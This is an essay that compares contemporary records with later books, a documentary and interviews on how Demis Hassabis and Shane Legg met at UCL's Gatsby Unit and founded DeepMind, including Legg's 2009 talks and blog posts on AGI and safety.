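# How books, a documentary and interviews tell the story of DeepMind's origins at the UCL Gatsby Unit

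## The Gatsby Unit and the records of 2008 to 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded the artificial intelligence company DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Its best-known systems are AlphaGo, which beat leading professionals at the board game Go, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The founders aimed to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do the range of mental tasks people can. Shortly before they started the company, Hassabis and Legg were both postdocs (researchers in fixed-term posts after a doctorate) at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit, a research group at University College London (UCL).

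Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) and the documentary *The Thinking Game* (2024) tell how the two men met there and why they left, as do the founders in interviews. The books and the film came out more than ten years after the events. Few documents date from the time, and most concern Legg: the announcement of his thesis defence, notices for two public talks, a report of one of those talks, and his blog. They are good evidence of where he was and what he was thinking about, but much weaker evidence of whom he was talking to.

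### The Gatsby Unit

Computational neuroscience uses mathematical models to study how the brain represents information, learns and decides. In January 1998, Hinde reported in *Pounds 10m centre to unlock brain's secrets* that UCL would open a unit for this work with £10 million from the Gatsby Foundation, one of the Sainsbury family's charitable trusts. The Unit dates from July of that year. The money was to last ten years, and Times Higher Education reported at the opening that it would pay for basic research in "artificial intelligence, neural networks and statistics".

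Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, came back from Toronto to be the founding director. Peter Dayan, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), was among the first four recruits, with Zoubin Ghahramani and Zhaoping Li. Hinton returned to Toronto in 2001 and Dayan took over. *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit*, an entry in neuroinf.pl's online directory last edited in May 2005, lists Dayan as director. Some later accounts are unclear about who came first. The citation in the University of Edinburgh's *Professor Peter Dayan awarded an honorary degree* calls Dayan the "founding Director", which the news reports of 1998 contradict.

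Hinton had been gone for years when Hassabis and Legg arrived at the Unit, and the director they would have known was Dayan. The order of directors matters because Hinton's work lies behind modern deep learning, which makes it easy to draw a line from him straight to DeepMind. The Sainsbury Family Charitable Trusts' *Neuroscience* comes close to doing so when it mentions a 2019 anniversary talk by Hassabis, as an alumnus, and in the next sentence credits Hinton with advancing deep learning during his time at the Unit. Both statements are fair, but together they could suggest a direct link.

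Dayan studied reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trying actions and revising its estimate of each one according to what follows. In temporal-difference learning, a version of this method, the agent learns from the gap between the reward it predicted and what it then receives or comes to expect. Dayan helped show that dopamine neurons in the midbrain behave as if they were signalling that gap. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Actions, Policies, Values, and the Basal Ganglia*, judged this account incomplete on its own and considered a brain with at least two control systems, a "model-free" one that relies on stored values of actions and a "model-based" one that works out consequences in advance.

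A person who wanted to build intelligent machines could join such a group without changing research subject. The Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* gives the Unit's objective as working out how both brains and machines perceive, act and above all learn, and its doctoral programme covers machine learning as well as neuroscience. According to the opening report, the Unit would have 100 scientists, but the Centre's later description adds up to about 35 people, including about ten postdocs. If the Unit was near that size in 2009, two postdocs who were regularly in the building would very likely have met.

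None of this made building AGI one of the Unit's aims. The Gatsby Charitable Foundation's *Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit* quotes the original aim as "neurobiologically realistic and computationally sound models of the way that the brain computes". A machine-learning method belonged there if it was good statistics or helped to explain the brain. Building AGI was a further ambition that a postdoc would have had to bring to the Unit.

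### How Hassabis and Legg got there

Before coming to Gatsby, Hassabis took a degree in computer science at Cambridge, worked at the games companies Bullfrog and Lionhead, and ran his own studio, Elixir, from 1998 to 2005. He then began a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience under Eleanor Maguire at UCL's Institute of Neurology, on how the brain supports memory and imagination. The institute is easy to confuse with Gatsby, since both belong to UCL and both had addresses on Queen Square in Bloomsbury. According to the curriculum vitae in Academia Europaea's *Demis Hassabis*, the doctorate ran from 2005 to 2009, and a Sir Henry Wellcome Fellowship followed in 2009 and 2010, held jointly at UCL, MIT and Harvard, with Gatsby as the UCL base.

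Hassabis's time as a Gatsby postdoc was short, and he divided it between the Unit and two institutions in Massachusetts. His curriculum vitae gives years but not months, and doesn't show how long he spent in each place. But he had been at UCL since 2005. The Unit runs a seminar series with speakers from elsewhere in the university, and as a doctoral student on the same square, he could have got to know people there long before he had a post in the building.

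Legg, a New Zealander who had trained in mathematics and worked as a software engineer, came from the theoretical side of AI. He defended his thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, at the Università della Svizzera italiana in Lugano, Switzerland, on 17 June 2008, with Marcus Hutter as his adviser. The abstract centres on AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it would need infinite computing power, but it serves as a standard for studying real systems.

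The same mathematics gave Legg a definition of intelligence, which he had published with his adviser the year before. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of human intelligence, extracted what they had in common and turned it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent and $E$ is the set of computable environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment. An agent scores well by earning reward across many environments, and simple environments count for more than complicated ones. The formula does not depend on how the agent works inside, so it scores a brain, a lookup table and a neural network in the same way.

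Legg's thesis is far from neuroscience, but it connects in two ways to what he encountered later. First, Legg showed that simple but extremely powerful prediction algorithms cannot exist. Powerful complex ones do exist, but he showed that nobody can prove a particular algorithm is one of them. This gives some reason to study the human brain, the one general intelligence already known to work, although the abstract does not draw that conclusion. The second connection is more direct. While looking for practical approximations to AIXI, Legg arrived at a new temporal-difference algorithm that tunes its own learning rate, so he was already working on the kind of learning that Dayan studied in the brain.

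No record found so far gives the date Legg started at Gatsby. A speaker's biography, TEDAI's *Shane Legg*, gives only durations: a year as a postdoc at the Swiss Finance Institute, modelling human decision-making, and then two years at Gatsby. These are hard to reconcile with the other dates, because a full year in finance after the June 2008 defence would put his arrival in mid-2009, and two years from then would run into 2011, after DeepMind's founding. Either the finance post overlapped with the end of his doctorate or the durations were rounded up. He had started at Gatsby by 15 October 2009, when a published notice described him as a postdoc there.

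The third founder, Mustafa Suleyman, had no part in the Unit: he came from charity and policy work and knew Hassabis through Hassabis's brother.

### Birkbeck, 31 October 2009

That October notice was for a free talk at Birkbeck, a separate college a few minutes' walk from UCL. The host was UKH+, a transhumanist group whose members discussed how technology might transform human beings. David Wood, who chaired the meeting, printed Legg's own seven-item outline in *Machine super intelligence* (2009), and it mostly follows the thesis. The first two items are what intelligence is and how to formalise it. The next three are Solomonoff induction (the theory of prediction on which AIXI rests), AIXI itself, and MC-AIXI, an approximation that an ordinary computer can run. The sixth is "Can the brain tell us anything useful for building an AI?" and the last is whether building a superintelligent machine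 is a good idea.

About 50 people came. Two days later, in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (2009), Wood described a presentation of 43 slides. Roughly the first 30 took about 100 minutes, with many interruptions from the audience. They included results from MC-AIXI, which had learned noughts and crosses, small mazes and a version of Pac-Man without any built-in knowledge of how to play, and was moving on to draughts. Wood connected the next 12 slides with the brain's reward system. That is a larger share than one item in seven would suggest, but probably not all 12 were about the brain, because Wood also mentions restricted Boltzmann machines, a machine-learning technique, among them.

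The last slide was the "Halloween Scenario", a picture of the early 2020s. Legg made three assumptions:

- desktop computers with petaflop power (a thousand million million operations a second) would be widely available;
- AI researchers would have powerful algorithms of the kind then called deep belief networks, an early form of deep learning;
- scientists would understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.

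Many groups would then be working on "brain-like AGI architectures", and the most promising would get time on supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. But nobody would yet have a practical theory of Friendly AI, meaning a way to make such a system reliably safe for people.

AIXI took up most of the afternoon but plays no part in this ending, at least in Wood's summary. Legg based his forecast on neural networks and neuroscience. He had also been asking specialists whether they would understand the brain's reinforcement learning system before 2020, and he reported on one slide that they typically expected to do so well before then. He did not name them. Gatsby, which Dayan ran, was an obvious place to find such specialists.

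### Oxford, 10 March 2010

Four months later Legg gave a seminar in Oxford, listed by the Oxford Martin School as *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (2010). The whole seminar was about the question that had been sixth on the Birkbeck list. Legg wrote in the abstract that two decades of neuroscience had begun to reveal "a fascinating system architecture", and that he would argue it offered "useful design insights for artificial general intelligence". AIXI appears only in the note about the speaker, as the work of his old supervisor. The note still places Legg at Gatsby, but it repeats the October biography almost word for word, so it is weaker evidence of his position that March than a newly written one would be.

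The two notices are weak evidence that Legg's new workplace was changing his thinking. He arrived with a theory of ideal agents, spent months among people who study learning in the brain, and then started to lecture on the brain. But these were only two talks, given on different occasions. A speaker giving an open two-hour survey to enthusiasts is likely to present his thesis, while a single seminar suits one question, which the hosts may have suggested. Legg may also have chosen Gatsby because he was already curious about the brain. He still spoke about his earlier subject in August 2010, when he presented an AIXI-based intelligence test for machines at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, according to Bayesian Investor's *Quantifying Artificial Intelligence* (2010).

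Legg's blog is better evidence than either notice. In his annual review of predictions, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009), Legg wrote that he had been "exposed to far more neuroscience than ever before" that year and that this had helped to clarify his thinking about the future of AI. The post dates from no later than 8 December 2009, when Fernhout quoted it to a mailing list in a message also headed *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (2009). Legg wrote it between the two talks and before DeepMind existed, so there was no company history to improve. He called Dayan "my current supervisor" and recommended Dayan's papers on dopamine. He had recently given a talk at the Unit on the singularity, the idea that machine intelligence might one day take off beyond human control or prediction. There was even a suggestion that he write a paper with Gatsby neuroscientists on what AGI designers could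 learn from the brain.

Legg said he had learned about reinforcement learning in the brain. People had often told him that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, but he thought that if the brain used temporal-difference learning, and switched between model-based and model-free control, those were good hints that a working AGI could too. Each such hint reduced the number of designs a builder had to search. This is close to Dayan's own research. Legg was much less hopeful about the cortex, which he thought was the hardest part of the brain to understand. He expected neuroscientists' work on it to be of little use to AGI for at least five years, and guessed that machine learning would supply a substitute first. His forecast for human-level AGI hardly changed. He had predicted 2025 throughout the previous decade and still thought it the most likely year.

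The evidence supports the view that Gatsby strengthened Legg's belief in reinforcement learning as a route to AGI and gave him biological arguments for it. But he had the ambition to build AGI before he came, and he was already thinking about how to organise the work. In a 2009 blog post, which *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes, he proposed "a kind of AGI VC company", a parent body that would back several teams, drop the ones that stalled and develop ideas about safety in the background.

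The December post does not mention Hassabis. Replying to a reader there, Legg wrote that he knew "very few people" who followed theoretical neuroscience, wanted to use it for AGI and also thought about the singularity, and that those he had asked roughly shared his forecast. He named none of them, but Hassabis might have been one. Legg also remarked in the same discussion that most AGI researchers he knew kept the term out of their papers "for fear of being labelled a crank", and people that careful in print would leave little record of their conversations.

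No record found so far shows when the two men first met. Neither Wood's report nor the Oxford notice places Hassabis in the audience, so neither can confirm or rule out the 2009 lecture that Mallaby describes. Going by the dates, the two could have met as fellow postdocs in 2009 or 2010, or earlier, while Hassabis was still Maguire's student across the square.

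## What three books say: Genius Makers, Supremacy and The Infinity Machine

The records from 2008 to 2010 show that Hassabis and Legg were in the same small unit, but none shows them together. The story of how they met therefore depends on what they and their colleagues told writers much later.

### Genius Makers

Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* came first, in March 2021. Metz covers technology for the New York Times, and Penguin Random House says his book is about an AI arms race among Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI. The computer scientist John Gilbey, in a review also titled *Genius Makers*, recommends Metz as a guide to "the intriguing corners of Silicon Valley and beyond". The publisher's description and the review are both about the industry that DeepMind helped to create. Neither shows how Metz describes the meeting of Hassabis and Legg, what he makes of the Gatsby Unit, or whether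 he connects DeepMind with Hinton's three years as the unit's director.

### Supremacy

Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* follows Hassabis and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who in Olson's view set out with ideals and ended by handing control of AI to large companies. On the early years, Olson quotes later recollections from Hassabis and Legg, as well as from Hassabis's former employer in the games business, a designer from Elixir, the investor Jaan Tallinn and several early DeepMind colleagues who remain anonymous. The main text doesn't always make clear which of them spoke to Olson and which had said it to someone else.

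Well before UCL, while Hassabis was running Elixir, he already had a long-term plan to make the studio a success, sell it and start an AI company. When Elixir failed, he turned to the brain because he saw it as the only proof in the universe that general intelligence is possible. If that is right, he never meant to stay in academia, and his doctorate was a detour on the way to a company he had wanted for years.

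Legg's ambition also came from outside the university. At 27 he picked up Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in a bookshop and read it in one sitting. Kurzweil, a futurist, argued from the steady growth of computing power that machines would overtake people within a few decades. Legg later did a doctorate in AI. Olson mentions in passing that Kurzweil's ideas had captivated the young Hassabis too, so Kurzweil had influenced both men years before either worked near Queen Square.

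Olson describes the meeting in one sentence and gives no date or place. Legg had written a thesis on machine superintelligence, and his supervisor suggested that he talk to Hassabis. Hassabis remembers finding a kindred spirit, someone who also saw this as one of the most important things a person could do.

The supervisor's role is puzzling. Legg had defended his thesis, supervised by Hutter, more than a year before the first dated notice of him at Gatsby. Hutter could have made the suggestion, since supervisors do recommend people in other countries. But he and Hassabis worked in very different fields, and the records from those years don't connect them.

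By December 2009 Legg had a second supervisor, Dayan, who ran the unit where Hassabis also held a post at about that time. A story about "my supervisor" could easily have become one about a thesis supervisor in the retelling or in translation (the wording here comes from the Lithuanian edition). If so, the director of the Gatsby Unit introduced two of DeepMind's founders to each other, a bigger contribution than Olson credits to the Unit. This is a guess, but it fits the dates and places better than the literal version, and a founder could confirm or correct it.

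Suleyman joined them next. He was 25, had dropped out of Oxford and had started a firm that helped resolve disputes. As a teenager he had been friends with Hassabis's brother George and had often visited the family home. He and the brothers had once gone to Las Vegas for a poker tournament, where they gave each other advice and shared the winnings. Hassabis now invited him to informal lunches at UCL, where he and Legg were talking about AGI. The three began meeting at a nearby branch of Carluccio's, an Italian restaurant chain, because, Legg says in Olson's book, they didn't want people to overhear their crazy talk about building AGI.

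The restaurant is probably the easiest detail in this chapter to believe. It comes from someone who was there, it is too odd and minor to help anyone's reputation, and it agrees with what Legg wrote in 2009 about researchers who avoided the term AGI in print. The lunches also fit the records, since two of the men were researchers with posts around the same square who could easily eat together, and the third had no post at UCL and would need an invitation.

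Olson does not name the Gatsby Unit in this account. She gives the setting only as UCL, where Hassabis took his doctorate, and the chapter doesn't explain what Legg was doing in London. Neuroscience so comes into the story only through Hassabis. His research had shown that the hippocampus, a part of the brain that scientists had associated mainly with memory, is also active in imagination. Olson takes this to mean that people partly rebuild a memory each time they recall it, and reports Hassabis's view that the brain uses the same process for navigation and planning. Legg supplies the forecasts about computing and superintelligence.

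That division is too simple, because by December 2009 Legg was already using what he had learned at Gatsby about reward in the brain to argue for a particular route to AGI. Leaving out the Unit makes it hard to see that both founders had a scientific interest in the brain by the time they started the company, or that they had developed it in different places through different kinds of research.

Olson gives a much fuller account of why they left. Hassabis thought that scientists who wanted to make discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize had to spend more than half their time applying for money. Even with the money, most universities couldn't give them enough computing power, and the best machines and many of the best people were at the large technology companies. He argued that they would be in their fifties by the time academia provided what they needed, which for Hassabis, born in 1976, meant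 a wait of at least 16 years. Academics didn't encourage them either. Legg recalls that every professor Hassabis consulted told him not even to think about it.

Some of this argument looks stronger now than it would have in 2010. AlexNet, the neural network that set off the current boom, came out of Hinton's laboratory at the University of Toronto in 2012, so a university group could still lead the field two years after DeepMind began. The complaint about grant applications doesn't fit Gatsby especially well, since a charity had funded the Unit from the start. But both men had fixed-term posts there, and they wanted a large team working on one problem for many years, which a small unit with a different purpose couldn't have given them.

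Olson also writes that Hassabis persuaded Legg that academia wouldn't do. Legg may not have needed much persuading, since he was already proposing an AGI company on his blog in 2009. That post might reflect earlier conversations with Hassabis, but it is at least as likely that the two men had formed similar plans independently.

### The Infinity Machine

Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, spent far more time with Hassabis. According to tianpan.co's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a blogger's long summary of Mallaby's book, the two talked regularly for three years and recorded over 30 hours of interviews, and Mallaby also interviewed colleagues, rivals and critics. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Infinity Machine*, the think tank's page for the book, lists Suleyman, Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, among those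 interviewed.

Mallaby formally proposed the book to Hassabis in the week that ChatGPT went viral, according to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), notes on an interview with him. Hassabis's response was "This is war." The conversations behind the book therefore took place at least 13 years after the events at UCL, when newspapers and governments were already discussing the danger of AI. A founder looking back on 2009 would have had good reason to remember the parts about danger.

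In Mallaby's version, Hassabis first bonded with Legg in 2009 at a lecture on the danger of superintelligent machines. TBPN Digest briefly tells the same story, describing the lecture as one on AI safety and giving no venue. The blogger at tianpan.co says Hassabis met Legg at the Gatsby Unit in 2009, during Legg's fellowship, and doesn't mention a lecture there. The blog is weak evidence that Mallaby himself names the Unit, because the blogger may have added material from elsewhere. The same passage quotes Legg's 2011 interview with LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and Legg's short biographies also mention Gatsby.

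At least two known talks from 2009 could be the lecture. Legg's talk at Birkbeck is the obvious candidate because it ended with the Halloween Scenario and its warning about safety. Legg also gave a talk on the singularity at the Gatsby Unit itself. A talk there would make the lecture consistent with the blogger's version, and a fellow postdoc, or a doctoral student from across the square, could easily have been in the audience. The Birkbeck talk matches the subject better, but only because David Wood wrote down what Legg said there, and no comparable report exists for the Gatsby talk.

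Hassabis and Legg may also both have been listening to someone else's lecture. "Bonded" doesn't have to mean "met", either. They could have known each other by sight for months, or talked at a supervisor's suggestion, before a lecture gave them something to discuss in depth. On that reading, Mallaby and Olson don't contradict each other about the meeting.

In this book, as in Olson's, UCL's contribution to DeepMind's ideas is mostly Hassabis's doctoral research. According to tianpan.co, patients with damage to the hippocampus had trouble imagining new experiences as well as remembering old ones. Hassabis drew a design principle from this, that a general intelligence must be able to build a model of the world and run possible futures in it. The blogger traces DeepMind's later work on reinforcement learning, self-play and planning to this one insight.

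The hippocampus finding does not support a claim that strong. Reinforcement learning is much older, and Dayan and two colleagues wrote about model-based control in the brain in 2005, two years before *Science* named the hippocampus result one of its breakthroughs of the year. Hassabis also did his doctoral work at the Institute of Neurology, so that work is not evidence about Gatsby.

The hero of reinforcement learning in Mallaby's story is David Silver, a friend of Hassabis's from Cambridge and a co-founder of Elixir. Silver came across the standard textbook on the subject in 2004 and went to the University of Alberta to do a doctorate with one of its authors, Richard Sutton. The blogger presents Hassabis and Silver as complementary, with Hassabis bringing the theory from neuroscience and Silver the mathematics of how to train a machine. Silver was certainly important to DeepMind's later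 work, but this version skips Legg, a closer source of expertise in reinforcement learning. Legg was there when the company began, and had already worked on the subject for his thesis and then under Dayan.

Silver's role also changes how Legg enters the story. In Millicosm's *Book Review* of Mallaby, Hassabis had decided by the end of his doctorate to build AGI and needed a team, but Silver still felt burned by Elixir, so Hassabis turned to Legg. On that reading, Legg joined a project Hassabis already had in mind, whereas in Olson's account the project takes shape over lunch. The difference affects how much credit Legg gets, and the people who could best settle the question all have a stake in the answer.

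Olson explains the decision to leave mainly by the need for money and computing power. In these summaries of Mallaby, both are much less prominent than loneliness. According to tianpan.co, most computer scientists in 2009 regarded people who talked seriously about AGI with something between scepticism and pity, and Hassabis was looking for allies. The two explanations are compatible, because an idea viewed that way within its field is unlikely to get funding there.

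### Whether fear of AI brought them together

If the shared interest of Hassabis and Legg was the danger of AI, the Gatsby Unit is much less important to DeepMind's origins. They would just have happened to work there, and the company's ideas would have come from the small circle of writers and researchers who were already discussing superintelligence. Legg belonged to that circle, and Millicosm calls him Hassabis's link to it. If their shared interest was instead the brain, the unit has a fair claim to have shaped the company, because it was devoted to the mathematics of learning in brains and machines.

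It would also change what the company was for. A founder who mainly wants to understand intelligence can publish everything and welcome others to the field, while one who fears the result has a reason to get there first and keep control. A LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby attributes something like the second motive to Hassabis, saying he hoped to manage the risk by gathering the best developers into a single team. The reviewer also sees a tension between Hassabis's image of himself as a pure scientist who values knowledge for its own sake and his image of himself as Ender Wiggin, the boy in Orson Scott Card's novel *Ender's Game* on whom humanity's survival depends. Hassabis read the novel during his doctorate and, as Mallaby tells it, felt that someone had finally written a book about him.

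Olson disagrees, writing that Hassabis did not believe the growing warnings that superintelligent machines might one day threaten or even destroy humanity. He expected AGI to solve humanity's greatest problems, and he wanted it to answer questions about the universe and where people came from. Several people remember him as a practising Christian, and one of them describes the search for God as his main motive for building AGI. In this account, concern about safety came later and from an outsider, Tallinn, who had made a fortune as one of the creators of Skype and had come to believe some of the most extreme warnings about AI. Tallinn invested partly to keep an eye on the project, and he pressed DeepMind to hire people to work on safety. Peter Thiel, the other early backer, worried instead that the singularity might come too late.

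Olson's evidence is uneven. She states in her own voice that Hassabis did not believe the warnings, and quotes nobody in support. Tallinn knew something milder, that Hassabis worried less than he did. Tallinn worried so much that Hassabis could still have worried a good deal. Olson also argues at the start of the book that science-fiction scenarios distract people from more insidious harms, such as racism and the possible collapse of creative industries. A writer with that view is unlikely to look for fear of extinction among a founder's motives.

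Mallaby leans the other way. The book's main comparison is with Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist drawn to a beautiful problem and haunted by the result, and a founder who knew the danger from the beginning fits that comparison very well. Olson uses the same history to make a different point. Two former employees recall that Hassabis had read *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*, and he took from it the idea of organising research by splitting a big task into parts and giving each to a separate group of scientists.

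Mallaby's readers also disagree about what the book shows. The blogger at tianpan.co writes that Hassabis and Legg had independently reached "the same alarming conclusion", but a few paragraphs later writes that Legg supplied an awareness of the danger that the other founders lacked. These claims can't both be quite right. Millicosm concludes from the whole book that Hassabis has never acted as if he believed the singularity was near, but that is a judgement on his later career and doesn't settle what he thought at 33.

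The two accounts are fairly easy to reconcile. Anyone who lectured on the danger of superintelligent machines in 2009 was also saying that such machines were possible, which hardly any scientists would say. Hassabis could have been delighted to find someone who took AGI seriously, while sharing only some of the fear or none of it. His own words in Olson suggest this, since he recognised in Legg a sense of how important the work was. He might well describe the occasion accurately to Mallaby as a lecture about danger, and a reader in 2026 would naturally assume that the danger had drawn him.

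Legg's position is much clearer, because the evidence for it doesn't depend on anyone's memory. His Birkbeck talk and his proposal for an AGI company, both from the same year, dealt with safety. Olson leaves this out of her account of the founding and mentions only that Legg moved among people who hoped for the closest possible union between humans and AGI. So at least one founder was concerned with safety before DeepMind had any investors. The only evidence of whether Hassabis shared this concern in 2009 is what he and others said afterwards.

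## What The Thinking Game and the founders' interviews say

Olson and Mallaby retell what the founders remember, while in *The Thinking Game*, Greg Kohs's documentary about Hassabis, the founders tell the story on camera. The film premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June 2024 and is distributed by Google DeepMind, according to Wikipedia's *The Thinking Game*. Google made it free on Google DeepMind's YouTube channel from 25 November 2025. By mid-January it had close to 300 million views, as Cohen (2026) reported in *There's a Hit Movie Set Deep Inside an AI Lab*. Few of those viewers will have read Olson or Mallaby, so the film's account of how Hassabis and Legg met is probably the best known.

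### A company's film about itself

The collaboration began when Hassabis asked Google Creative Lab, where the producer Gary Krieg worked, whether it could send a camera crew to Seoul, where AlphaGo was about to play the champion Lee Sedol. Krieg and Kohs made a first documentary about that match and then stayed on, with access to every team at DeepMind, as they explain in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*. Google paid for the second film and kept the copyright, according to The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026). The copyright line on Apple TV's *The Thinking Game* (2024) names DeepMind Technologies Limited.

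Hassabis's words are still his own, and a film that his company paid for is about as good a source as there is on how he likes to tell the story. It is much weaker evidence on anything missing from it, because an outsider can't tell whether Kohs cut something for length, for clarity or to please the company.

The Express Tribune calls the film flattering but says critics who dismiss it as advertising miss the point. That seems fair for the scenes Kohs shot himself, such as the one in which a member of the AlphaFold team admits "We knew we sucked" after its disappointing first attempt at protein folding. But that failure comes before a triumph, and nobody in the film mentions the failure of Hassabis's games studio, Elixir.

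Kohs first came across Hassabis in 2016, so he filmed none of the founding and had to rely on people's memories and others' footage for 2009 and 2010. Krieg recalls Hassabis advising early on that the film focus on why the scientists were doing the work rather than how. That was sensible for a film about protein folding, but a film about motives can easily leave out who introduced two postdocs and in which building.

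### The founding sequence

The story of the founding starts a little after the third minute and lasts almost four minutes. Hassabis says he chose neuroscience to find inspiration for AI in the brain. Someone who evidently knew him at UCL remembers asking what the "end game" of his doctorate was, and Hassabis answered that he wanted to solve intelligence. He explains that the brain is the only proof we have that general intelligence is possible. He thought that "someone in this building" ought to be as interested in it as he was, "and then Shane's name popped up."

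The film includes nothing else about how the two men met. Hassabis doesn't name the building. Viewers have just heard about a doctorate, so they will probably picture the Institute of Neurology, where he was studying for it. But Legg's only known post at UCL was at the Gatsby Unit. If Hassabis meant a building where they both worked, it was the Gatsby Unit's, and he was a postdoc looking for an ally in 2009 or 2010. He may instead have been speaking loosely about the research groups around Queen Square.

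The line is compatible with both Olson's and Mallaby's accounts, since a person can come across a name on a staff list, in a notice for a talk or in a conversation with a supervisor. It adds that Hassabis was already looking for an ally. In the film he hears of Legg before meeting him, whereas in Olson's account a supervisor sends Legg to him. These could both be true if the same person, or the same small group, mentioned each man to the other.

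After footage of Legg giving a talk, one of the founders says they felt like "the keepers of a secret". Hassabis adds that he and Legg knew no one in academia would support what they were doing. AI was almost an embarrassing word in academic circles, where people who said they worked on it weren't seen as serious scientists. So he convinced Legg that starting a company was the right way to do it.

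On AGI, Hassabis's account agrees with what Legg wrote in 2009 about researchers who kept the term out of their papers. As a description of academic attitudes to AI in general, it goes too far, and it fits the Gatsby Unit particularly badly. The Unit had opened with money for AI research, Legg gave a talk on the singularity there, and somebody suggested a joint paper on AGI, so his colleagues did not treat the subject as an embarrassment. But nobody was offering to pay for a large team for ten or twenty years, and Hassabis may not be distinguishing between academic interest and funding on that scale.

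The line about convincing Legg matches Olson's version, but this isn't independent confirmation, because Hassabis is probably behind both.

The film then turns to funding. Peter Thiel, the first big investor, wanted the company in Silicon Valley. Hassabis insisted on London, partly because he knew of "really amazing people" who had trained at Cambridge, Oxford and UCL. He is the only person in the film who names UCL, and he mentions it only as a place to recruit from, while nobody mentions Gatsby or Dayan.

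Nobody in the film mentions Suleyman either. The reviewer at Ain't It Cool News came away believing that Hassabis had founded DeepMind with Legg and "venture capitalist Peter Thiel", not Suleyman. The mistake is easy to make because the film presents two founders and then a famous backer. By the time of the premiere, Suleyman was running an AI division at Microsoft, one of Google's main competitors. That gave Google a reason not to promote him, but there is no evidence that this is why he is missing. Kohs had less than an hour and a half to cover Hassabis's whole career, and he left out most of the people in Hassabis's life.

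### The footage from 2010

The old footage of Legg is easy to misread. Right after the line about his name popping up, a host introduces him as "our next speaker today", a New Zealander who trained in maths and classical ballet. Legg then asks whether machines are becoming more intelligent or only faster. Most viewers will assume this is where Hassabis first saw him. Anyone who has also read Mallaby could take it for the 2009 lecture where the two men are supposed to have bonded.

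About twenty seconds later, though, Legg talks about work "with my colleague Demis Hassabis", so at least that part of the footage was filmed after they met. Kohs had no recording of the first meeting and used existing footage, as documentary makers usually do.

The clip of Legg most likely comes from the Singularity Summit of August 2010. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010) lists his talk there as "Universal measures of intelligence", and his question in the clip would be a natural opening for it. Bayesian Investor, who thought it the most interesting talk of the Summit, describes a test that automatically scores a program on more than 1,000 environments, which is one way to find out whether machines are getting more intelligent. Legg told the audience that he had done much of the work on the test in the previous week.

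The question alone doesn't identify the event. Legg had asked nearly the same thing in the outline for his Birkbeck talk that Wood published in October 2009, wondering whether anyone was closer to an intelligent machine than 20 or 30 years before. But Legg was the only speaker at Birkbeck that afternoon and at his Oxford seminar the following March, and the host's phrase "our next speaker today" suggests an event with several speakers. The remark about Hassabis may come from another moment at the Summit, where Legg also sat on a panel about narrow and general intelligence, or from another event.

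Hassabis spoke at the same Summit, under the title "Combining systems neuroscience and machine learning: a new approach to AGI". Systems neuroscience is the study of how the parts of the brain work together. Kohs places the opening of this talk, in which Hassabis promises to discuss different approaches to building AGI, between the two clips of Legg. In another clip, which Kohs uses in the passage about raising money, Hassabis is about to explain how neuroscience might help to build AGI. This fits the title so closely that the clip must be from the same talk or a very similar one. Kohs therefore seems to have used footage from a single conference to illustrate the first meeting, the shared obsession and the search for investors.

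The clips also seem inconsistent with the talk of a secret, because both men were explaining their plans from a stage and the organisers put the recordings online. DeepMind did keep quiet about its work for its first two years, as one of its early members says later in the film, but in August 2010 the secret can only have been a conviction that few others shared.

The footage is better evidence than the film makes of it, once it is dated properly. The notices and blog posts from 2009 and early 2010 never link Hassabis and Legg, but the Summit programme does. If Legg's remark dates from the same weekend, it shows that they were already collaborating and roughly on what. He says they were looking at ways to bring in ideas from "theoretical neuroscience", which was the Gatsby Unit's field and which he had learned from people there. By "colleague" he could have meant a fellow postdoc or a partner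 in the company they were about to start, and that summer he probably meant both.

The remark also counts against the usual account of their division of labour, in which Hassabis supplies the neuroscience and Legg the theory of intelligence. The titles of the two Summit talks support that account, since Hassabis spoke about the brain and Legg about measuring intelligence. But when Legg describes the project, he treats the neuroscience as joint work, as one would expect given that he had taught a seminar on the architecture of the brain five months earlier.

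### Gatsby's subjects without Gatsby

Later in the film a college friend, evidently David Silver, says that he and Hassabis were both interested in computational neuroscience as students at Cambridge. No one else in the film uses the term. If the friend remembers correctly, Hassabis, who graduated in 1997, knew about the Unit's field before the Unit opened in 1998. Being interested in a field as a student is very different from working in it, but the interest makes Gatsby look like a natural place for him to end up rather than the place where he discovered the subject.

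Another connection comes up when DeepMind's researchers explain their first big success, a program that taught itself to play Atari video games from the pixels and the score. It combined deep learning with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program estimates how much reward each possible action will eventually bring and corrects its estimates as it plays. One researcher calls Q-learning one of the oldest methods in the field, but nobody mentions that Peter Dayan helped establish it. In 1992, he and Chris Watkins, who had invented the method, published a proof that its estimates settle on the right values if the program tries every action in every situation often enough.

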